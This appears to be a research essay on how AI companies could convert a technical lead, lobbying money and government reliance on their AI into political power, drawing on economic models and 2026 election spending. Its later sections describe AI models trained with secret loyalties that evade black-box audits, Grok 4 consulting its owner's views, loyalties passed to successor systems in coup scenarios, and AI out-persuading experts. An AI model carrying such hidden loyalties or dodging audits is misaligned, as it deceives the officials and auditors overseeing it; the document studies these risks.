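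Davidson considers copying the most serious obstacle. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn most by directing production abroad. In his example, their systems teach German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and Germany ends up with the robots. The factory owners may keep most of the gains if several AI companies compete for the work, though a monopolist could keep most of them for itself. In the LessWrong discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter replied that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI systems did the research, because there would be no human employees to leak them or spy. This secrecy would protect research methods better than robots, because a buyer can take a robot apart.

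A single company would have to grow more. In Davidson's version, it first gains a monopoly on frontier AI and then has to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. Suppose it somehow obtains $1 trillion worth, over four times what Anthropic could buy with its cash and share sales. It would have to double that nine times to reach $512 trillion. If its monopoly lasted nine more months, its machines would have to double its capital every month. Davidson had estimated that each doubling would take about a year, so the monopoly would have to last about nine years.

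He later added that doubling could be faster if an intelligence explosion had already happened. He still considers the outcome plausible but unlikely. A company can coordinate more easily than a country, but a government would have strong security reasons to intervene as the factories multiplied. However, a company would need far less than half of the world's output to make a government ceremonial.

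### How one company could get a lasting lead

The monopoly in Davidson's argument would probably come from an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why progress might accelerate so sharply. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. The compute used to train leading models had been growing 4.5-fold a year, and algorithms had been becoming about three times as efficient each year. Together, these trends amount to more than a tenfold improvement each year, and later refinements, such as training models to use tools, may triple that. AI's growth hardly changes total research effort while AI does little of the research, but once AI does as much as people do, the total starts to grow at close to AI's own rate.

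Chips still take time to manufacture, so the fastest part of this loop would be software. When an AI researcher finds a more efficient algorithm, the same chips can run more AI researchers, who look for the next improvement. But good ideas become harder to find, so progress accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, and it slows down if efficiency less than doubles. Daniel Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), tentatively concluded that past data favoured acceleration, although a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent it.

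The company that began to accelerate first could move a long way ahead. A three-month lead is small at today's pace, but if research became ten times faster, it would amount to two and a half years of progress at the present rate. A rival that started three months later would go through the same acceleration, however, and might catch up when the leader reached the limits of its methods or its chips. To stay ahead, the first company would have to use its lead to gain something that rivals could not copy, for example by buying most of the available compute or persuading the government to adopt rules that favoured it.

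At least one company openly intends to automate its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies "closing the loop", meaning using AI to improve AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, the company also told investors that such research might advance its models' abilities faster than its safety measures. A prospectus is meant to attract buyers and protect the company from lawsuits, so neither statement is strong evidence that the plan will work.

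### Evidence of acceleration

AI companies report that AI is quickly taking over their research work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, its AI system, had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings by its own models. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to the news site Help Net Security.

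These figures describe who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If AI completed 26% of a research project instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the project would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. To double the speed, AI would have to eliminate half of the time. It could achieve more by running experiments that nobody would otherwise have attempted, but only if the results were good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results.

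Measurements of the models themselves show no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. The highest score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, about 16 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024. A doubling would have meant about 28. The index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before it, so progress can change speed abruptly, but that increase came well before AI led much research. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, and a company could be further ahead internally.

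No company has had the best released model for long. On 7 September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest score, 53, on an index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, a newer Anthropic model had reached 58. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. There was still a gap in September 2026, when the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed a score of about 46 for its open-weight model. But a government that lost access to the best system could still run a fairly recent one on its own computers.

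Customers' spending is much more concentrated among a few companies than capability is. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a total of 88%. In 2023, OpenAI had held half of the market and Anthropic only 12%, so businesses evidently can switch suppliers, but they mostly switch among the same three.

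### The kind of lead that would matter

A government can tolerate a supplier much richer than itself if it can switch to another. A company would gain political power if it led in something the government cannot do without, and kept that lead for longer than the government needed to find a replacement. Governments are slow; for example, the US Department of Justice sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020, and the court did not decide on remedies until September 2025. A company with a five-year lead could have rebuilt much of the state's administration around its own systems before such a case ended.

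AI companies' leads over their rivals now last weeks or months, and those rivals can supply nearly the same service. During an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could be enough to make a government depend on one company, if officials needed the newest systems to detect cyberattacks or to check what the company's AI was doing. Older models would then be a poor substitute, even if they were far better than anything available in 2026. It would also matter who controlled the company. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as leaving its founders largely in charge indefinitely through a special class of share, which would let a small group decide how to use such a lead without the agreement of most shareholders.

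Three companies of roughly equal ability could also obstruct a government, even if none pulled ahead of the others. If all three opposed a tax or a safety law, switching from one to another would not help the government. But they would have to stay united, and each could win the others' government contracts by dropping its opposition.

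## How corporate money and expertise become law

A company can influence a government's laws without rivaling its budget, because politics is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. AI political committees spent $79 million on races for the US Congress in the 2026 elections, according to an independent tracker that Stan (2026) cites in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Anthropic took in more than twice that amount every day in the third quarter. Money does not reliably buy legislation, or the leading companies could already write most of the law that concerns them. They often lost in 2026, but they might not keep losing if AI made influence cheaper and its owners richer.

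### Captured democracy

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, models how an elite can keep its power after other people gain the vote. One of its starting cases is the American South, where former slaves gained the vote after the Civil War but landowners kept a plantation economy with low wages and little freedom for workers to move. In the model, when citizens gain formal (*de jure*) power, the elite has a reason to acquire more *de facto* power, which comes from wealth, weapons or good organisation.

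In the model, a small elite of M members competes with a much larger number of citizens over economic rules. Each member of the elite spends an amount θ on influence, which could mean lobbying, bribery or private militias, and each unit of spending yields φ units of power. The elite's power is therefore

P(elite) = φMθ

and the citizens' power is

P(citizens) = ω + η

Here ω is how well the citizens happen to organise, which varies unpredictably, and η is the advantage democracy gives them. Without democracy, η is zero. Citizens could also spend money, but each has so little at stake that in equilibrium none does.

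The elite chooses the rules whenever its power at least equals the citizens'. Each member keeps spending until one more dollar would bring back exactly one dollar in expected gains:

φ × f(φMθ − η) × G = 1

G is what a member gains if the elite wins, including the benefit of a stronger position later. The function f measures how much one more unit of power raises the chance of winning. The same condition applies without democracy, except that η disappears. It can hold in both cases only if φMθ − η comes to the same number, so each member spends more under democracy:

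θ(democracy) = θ(no democracy) + η/(φM)

The extra spending cancels the citizens' advantage exactly. The elite pays more than before and wins just as often.

Suppose a company would gain $200 million by winning a contest over a law. Each million dollars it spends buys one unit of power, and voting gives citizens 20 units. Let x be the company's power minus the citizens' power, and let the company's chance of winning be 1 − e^(−x/50). The company does best at x = 69, where it wins 75% of the time. Reaching that point costs $69 million in a country without elections and $89 million in a country with them.

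In the basic version of the model, an elite that wins can also abolish democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson then make abolition harder than setting economic policy, by requiring an extra amount of power, ξ. Elections continue but the elite chooses the economic rules whenever

P(citizens) ≤ P(elite) < P(citizens) + ξ

They call this *captured democracy*, the closest thing in formal economics to a ceremonial government. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the elite gets its preferred rules more often in a democracy than without one, because it also spends in the hope of ending democracy.

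### When the capture fails

The cancellation is exact only if money works equally well in both systems. If a free press or honest courts make bribes and threats less effective under democracy, the elite wins less often there. Moderate reforms may only make capture more expensive, but a large enough democratic advantage can make the elite give up. In the example, raising the vote's value from 20 units to 80 would only make the company spend $149 million and win as often as before. At 81 units, the cost would exceed the expected gain of $150 million, so the company would do best to spend nothing.

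Companies that share a goal also face a free-rider problem, because each gains from a favourable law whether or not it paid for the lobbying. Acemoglu and Robinson found that a larger elite spends less per member and wins less often. If three companies split the $200 million, each weighs another dollar of lobbying against only a third of the benefit.

The model has one elite, whose members all want the same thing. A rival company that backed the citizens would add to η. In the example, a rival whose money was equally effective could make the first company give up by committing $61 million. A legal limit on spending works more directly, because it stops the company from spending enough to overcome the voters' advantage. The table applies these changes to the same contest.

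| Elections, with one change at a time | Company spending | Chance that the company wins |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $89 million | 75% |
| Three companies share the gain | At most $34 million in total | At most 25% |
| The law caps spending at $40 million | $40 million | 33% |
| Influence becomes ten times cheaper | $20 million | 97.5% |

AI agents could bring about the last of these changes by reading every bill in every state legislature, drafting amendments, preparing testimony and writing a different advertisement for each voter, at a fraction of what lobbyists and consultants charge. In the example, the company then spends less than a quarter as much and almost always wins. Falling political spending would therefore be poor evidence that companies were losing influence.

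Citizens could use the same tools, but this would help them less than it seems. If the company stands to gain $200 million and each citizen stands to lose $20, AI would have to make a citizen's dollar ten million times as effective as the company's to give each citizen the same incentive to spend. AI might help citizens more by making it easier for large numbers of them to coordinate. But extreme automation would take away their power to strike and greatly increase what companies could gain from a favourable law.

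### Whose wishes become policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known evidence that money influences American policy. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, recorded the positions of the main interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

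Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a change about 18% of the time when only a fifth of affluent people favoured it, and 45% of the time when four fifths did. Organised interest groups, especially business groups, also had considerable influence. After accounting for both, they found that the opinions of middle-income people made almost no difference.

Critics replied that the two income groups mostly wanted the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion mattered. Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical test tended to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. Gilens had an answer in his earlier book *Affluence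 and Influence* (2012), which examined proposals on which the groups' support differed by at least ten percentage points. Policy on these proposals followed the affluent and hardly responded to anyone else.

It seems safe to conclude that middle-income Americans often get the policies they want, partly because richer people want them too. The study cannot show how much influence a few company owners have, because people at the 90th income percentile are largely successful professionals. It is also weakest as evidence about extreme automation, because the interests of owners and everyone else would differ much more than they did in 1981–2002.

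The classic research on outright state capture concerns the former communist countries. In *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (2000), Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann used a 1999 survey of companies in 22 of them. They counted a case as state capture only if a company paid officials, and they separated this from petty bribery over how officials apply the rules. Companies reported how much their business was affected by the sale of official decisions such as parliamentary votes, presidential decrees and court rulings. About 40% of companies in Azerbaijan reported a significant effect, compared with fewer than 10% in Hungary and Slovenia.

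Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann found that in the most captured countries, companies that bought laws grew faster than their competitors, while petty bribery brought no such benefit. The buyers were often new companies trying to catch up with older ones that had inherited their connections to the state. Officials could therefore sell to any of many competing buyers. A handful of AI companies dealing with one government would be in a much stronger position than those buyers were.

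### Writing the text

Companies also influence law by doing legislators' work for them. In 2013 The New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill on financial derivatives. Congress passed a version of the bill the following year.

Interest groups do the same in state legislatures by circulating model bills, which a legislator can introduce after changing little more than the name of the state. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, used software to compare nearly a million bills. It found more than 10,000 bills over eight years that sponsors had copied almost entirely from model legislation, and over 2,100 of these became law. Businesses wrote some of the model bills, and campaigners on the right and left wrote others. The count leaves out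 bills that express a model bill's ideas in different words, which an AI system could now write in seconds.

In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that state legislators with less time, staff and experience were more likely to use model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that brings companies and conservative state legislators together. Nearly every legislator lacks expertise in AI policy, and AI companies have most of it.

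### The attempt to stop state AI laws

Several American states have passed AI laws, but Congress has passed no general one. Many technology companies want a single federal standard that *preempts*, or overrides, state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI rules as part of a large budget bill. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). The vote was a clear defeat for the companies that had wanted the moratorium, but the margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, its main supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

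President Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Governors and legislators in both parties objected, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

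Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both challenged it in court but before any judge had ruled. The new version mainly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits were not the only reason for the change, since Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

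### Rival war chests

The companies' allies also turned to elections. A *super PAC* is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on a campaign, as long as it does not coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. It supports light regulation and a federal standard that overrides state laws.

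Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. The next year Congress passed a law favourable to the industry. Brown's defeat may have mattered less for removing his vote than for showing his colleagues that they could lose their seats if they opposed the industry.

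Both industries' advertisements usually avoid the subject their donors care about. Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat examined more than 300 online campaigns for AI-funded committees (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's "MAGA" movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Candidates who win this way know who helped them, though voters have given them no mandate on AI.

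A second network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules. It has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The model's assumption of a single elite therefore does not hold in American AI politics. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) reported that Anthropic has said the network's nonprofit may not use the company's donations for elections.

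The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's main AI safety law, who ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he said in his victory speech that he would not take direction from either company. If the aim was to keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat, the spending did not work. It may still have shown other candidates that leading on AI safety can draw heavy spending against them.

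### What the committees spent

Published totals for the 2026 campaign differ by more than a factor of two, mostly because they cover different things.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | The two main networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests | Stan |
| At least $117 million | All midterm spending by the two networks, partly from their own figures | NDTV Profit |

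The largest total comes from adding two figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*: more than $63 million for Public First, by its own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Only part of this went directly to congressional races. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $10 million on the general election. The remaining $17 million or so probably went to state politics, issue advertising and running costs. For example, the network had funded a committee backing a candidate for governor of Florida.

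Double counting can also inflate the totals. *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) reports that one committee in the Public First network received nearly $10 million from an affiliated nonprofit in one quarter, as well as money from another Public First committee. Adding up what each committee paid out would count some of these dollars twice.

Figures for the Bores race vary because the sources counted different groups. Fortune (2026) put the total at $27 million, including $19 million from several groups that supported Bores, while Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two main networks alone.

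The Leading the Future network announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) reported that the research group OpenSecrets had traced a little over $75 million in federal filings by June 2026. That total is consistent with later figures, which showed that the network had spent at least $54 million and had just over $20 million left. The $125 million presumably included pledges, or money in the network's nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors.

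### Money against voters

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the AI industry's riskiest campaign spending failed. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

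Win rates are a misleading measure of the networks' power. NDTV Profit reported that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of the 41 were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Supporting a certain winner does not change who sits in Congress, though it may give the donor access to that member.

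Money probably goes further in primaries, because few people vote, party labels do not help them choose, and the parties' own large committees rarely spend much. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a committee with funding from Brockman bought $877,000 of advertisements for his opponent. "I got crushed," he told the Los Angeles Times (2026). A margin that large suggests that he might have lost even without the advertisements.

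Republicans lost almost everywhere in November, so any committee that supported them would have a poor record whatever it stood for, and the results should not be treated as a referendum on AI. Even so, more than half of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice, and two thirds thought that AI would do society more harm than good. Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, nearly three times the AI committees' total for the whole country, and they lost most of the statewide races (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Brown, whom crypto money had helped to remove two years earlier, won a Senate seat in Ohio.

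These results suggest that it is hard to defeat voters with money on questions they notice and care about. They are less reassuring about questions voters overlook, such as a definition in a bill or an exemption in a regulation. The crypto industry also got its law before Brown came back, and one new senator cannot repeal it alone.

### Laws that companies support

Companies sometimes support regulation, and a law they help to shape may suit them better than no law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 its author, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed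 the bill, and the governor signed it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's governor then had Bores's bill rewritten to resemble the California law before she signed it, so a text that Anthropic had endorsed became the model for a second state. Anthropic did not necessarily dictate either law, and a transparency law that passes may protect people better than a strict one that a governor vetoes. But companies had considerable influence over which version could pass. In 2026 Wiener won a seat in Congress with help from Public First, whose largest known donor is Anthropic. The company may sincerely want strict rules, but legislators who agree with it would still owe part of their success to a business they have to regulate.

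The federal government has settled for voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. No court can enforce the accord, and a company could leave it without persuading Congress to change the law.

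### The new Congress

The election's effect is clearest in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote before the vote. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November, Trahan published a plan to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. She also wants audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

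Other moves are at an early stage. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, and leading Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies once they take control in January. However, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own authority over the subject. Nvidia, the chip company whose exports to China the Democrats intend to investigate, has been looking for lobbyists with Democratic connections.

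Any strict federal law would also need to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so even if united they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Opponents of regulation can therefore block a bill with far less support than they would need to pass one.

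State governments may act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more of them in November, and a state AI law does not need the president's signature.

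## How governments lose control of decisions by relying on company AI

A lobbyist has to compete for a legislator's attention with her staff, her voters and other lobbyists. A company whose AI prepares her briefings has an easier task, because it influences which options she considers. She can still reject anything the AI recommends, but if most of her knowledge comes from the same AI, she will rarely have grounds to do so.

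### When the adviser knows more than the official

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this kind of relationship. An official has the right to choose among several projects, and an adviser investigates them for her. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad that she would rather do nothing than pick one at random. The official learns how good the projects are with probability E, and the adviser does so with probability e.

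If the official has found out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the adviser has, he recommends his own favourite, and she accepts because it is still better for her than doing nothing. If neither has, nothing happens. The adviser therefore decides in a share

(1 − E) × e

of cases. The official keeps formal authority in all of them, but here the adviser has the real authority.

How much this costs her depends on how far their interests agree. Let her favourite project be worth 1 to her, and let the adviser's favourite be worth α to her on average. Leaving aside the effort of investigating, she can expect

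E + (1 − E) × e × α

Suppose a minister can judge 60% of the decisions that reach her, and her human advisers can judge 50%. She replaces the advisers with a company's AI, which can judge 95%. Over time, she and her staff stop looking into most questions themselves, until they can judge only 5%. The last row of the table shows what happens if she uses the same AI but keeps her own ability to judge.

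| | E | e | Adviser's share of decisions | Minister's result if α = 0.9 | Minister's result if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Company AI, little checking | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Company AI, checking as before | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

If the company's interests are close to hers, the minister does better after giving up most of her real authority. One reason is that the share of cases in which nobody knows enough to act falls from 20% to 5%. If α, the degree to which their interests agree, is only 0.5, giving up that authority lowers her result from 0.70 to 0.50. She breaks even when α is about 0.78. Aghion and Tirole also subtract the effort of investigating, which would make delegation look better still, because the minister now does far less of it.

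She has a good reason to stop checking. If she learns about the projects herself, she gains 1 − αe, the difference between the value of her favourite project and the value she could expect from following the adviser. With α at 0.9, that gain falls from 0.55 to about 0.15 when the better adviser arrives. The adviser also has more reason to investigate when she is less likely to overrule him. An AI company would likewise have more reason to invest in a product whose advice officials already follow, and as the advice improved, officials would gain even less from checking it.

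Overload and urgency have the same effect. An official responsible for many subjects has less time for each, and one facing a deadline is more likely to approve whatever is in front of her. AI could make both problems worse because it can produce proposals much faster than people can read them.

None of this explains why a minister would stop checking an adviser whose interests differed sharply from her own. With α at 0.5, she would still gain about 0.53 by learning for herself, so she would stop only if she were unable to check or mistaken about α. In the model both sides know α, but a real minister has to estimate it from experience, and she can independently judge only one decision in twenty. If she believed α was 0.9 when it was 0.5, she would expect a result of 0.86 and get 0.50, and few of the decisions she understood would reveal the difference.

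AI could also make officials better informed. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that a legislator who drafts bills with a trustworthy AI tool that he alone controls may serve voters better than one who relies on lobbyists. Such a tool would raise E, as in the last row of the table. So AI's effect on a government's authority depends heavily on who controls the AI.

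### From drafting to dependence

Governments usually start by using AI to write. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters that one councillor had written with ChatGPT. He told his colleagues only after the vote. Schneier and Sanders call it the first law written entirely by AI. By the end of 2024, 20% of legislative staff in American states reported using AI, and another 40% were considering it.

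The US Department of Transportation wants to use Google's Gemini to draft binding safety rules, according to ProPublica's *Government by AI?* (Coburn, 2026). Officials think AI could do 80% to 90% of the work that legal and policy experts now do (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the rules needed to be "good enough", not perfect. The department has already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not published when Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* appeared.

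Before a draft rule takes effect, American agencies normally have to publish it, consider the public's comments and explain their choices, and courts can strike down a rule that an agency cannot justify. But people who spend months writing a rule learn which alternatives they rejected and why, and if a company's AI drafts it in 20 minutes, there may be nobody in the department who knows.

The next step is relying on AI for advice. In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, began consulting AI for a second opinion on the ordinary meaning of words in a statute. Schneier and Sanders point out that judges may have no duty to disclose such use, so nobody knows how common it is. Newsom wrote openly about his use of AI, and a judge who compares an AI's answer with dictionaries and the parties' arguments still has a high E. The risk grows when the AI also summarises the arguments and finds the precedents.

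Some systems go beyond advice and help run public services. In January 2026, Medicare began a trial in six states that pays companies to use AI to identify wasteful treatments, which Medicare can then refuse to cover. The companies earn more when they prevent more spending, which critics have called a bounty on denying care. The government chose this incentive, so it has not lost control of the policy, but it has given the companies interests that differ from the patients'. A clinician has to review each refusal, but a hurried one who sees only the AI's summary would have little basis for overruling it.

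Military use of AI has spread quickly. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) reports that leading AI models serve millions of military personnel and support operational targeting. In 2021 the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments, said that it wanted to become "the US government's central operating system", according to Veitch (2025) in *Algorithmic A-Legality*. Veitch argues that AI becomes harder to withdraw as governments build it into more of their work. Courts can still hold the companies that build and run AI responsible, so he goes too far when he also claims that autonomous AI is escaping the law altogether because an AI system is not a legal person.

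The last step is to lose the staff who could take over from the AI. In March 2025 the US government closed 18F, an office of about 90 people who built software for federal agencies and helped them judge what contractors offered. The closure was a political choice that had little to do with AI, but it left agencies with less expertise of their own. So far there is little sign that any government has become unable to write its rules or run its services without AI.

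An older computer system suggests what could happen if officials trusted a supplier they could not check. In 1999 the state-owned British Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Errors in Horizon made it look as if money was missing from local branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran these branches, many after prosecutions by the Post Office itself. In 2019 a judge ruled that early versions of Horizon had been seriously unreliable, but the Post Office was still using the system in 2025 because its attempts to replace it had failed. Horizon could cause this harm without pursuing a goal or persuading anyone, because the people wrongly accused had no way to examine it and those in charge preferred to believe its figures.

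### Advisers with interests of their own

An AI adviser could be reliable on almost every question and biased on the few that matter to its maker. Google has little stake in pipeline safety, so the Transportation Department has no obvious reason to distrust Gemini's drafts on the subject. But the department also regulates self-driving cars, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Waymo, which operates them. Nobody has shown that Gemini favours Waymo, but if it did, the department's experience with Gemini on other subjects would not reveal it.

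Suppose a ministry makes 10,000 decisions a year with an AI system, and 100 of them affect the company that supplies it. Auditors who check 50 decisions at random have a 60% chance of seeing none of the 100. They would do much better by focusing on decisions that affect the supplier, but they would have to recognise them. A change to an electricity tariff may matter a great deal to a company that runs data centres, even if it never mentions AI.

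A bias of this kind could arise by accident from the text on which a company trains its AI, but a secret loyalty is deliberate. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, distinguishes secret loyalties from open ones, such as a directive in the published rules for a company's AI. Customers, journalists and regulators can object to a loyalty only if they know about it.

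The nearest known case in a widely used system is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. The behaviour may not have been deliberate. xAI said it was unintended and arose because the model had information about who made it. Users could see the behaviour because Grok displayed its searches. If the model had learned the same opinions in training, it would not have needed to look them up, and users would have had much more trouble noticing their influence.

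Researchers have begun planting hidden loyalties in AI models to test how well auditors can find them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small, freely available models to favour a particular politician in certain conversations. The models did so in about 70% of those conversations and almost never in others. Auditors who could only question the models found nothing, even when they knew the circumstances in which the loyalty would appear. When they knew the politician's name but not the circumstances, the most successful form of questioning worked in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the rest.

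Screening the training data for suspicious examples worked better, though it became less precise as those examples got rarer. Only the company that trained a model, or an auditor it gives access to the data, can do this screening. A government that only buys access to an AI system is limited to asking it questions.

Other hidden behaviours are easier to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool raised this to 58%, but it helped little with the models hardest to audit. The investigator was a small, cheap model, so a government with a stronger one might do better, but a company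 could put far more effort into hiding a loyalty than these researchers did.

In April 2025 Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* judged that it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of work by technical staff. It would be easier if AI did the research and few employees were watching. An executive could then order the company's AI to build the loyalty into the next generation of systems, which could pass it on to the one after that. Detection methods will improve, but auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were auditing.

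### How well AI persuades

An adviser can also win arguments with an official who has studied the subject. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy in writing with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

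The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a non-political conversation. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues then invited debaters back for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

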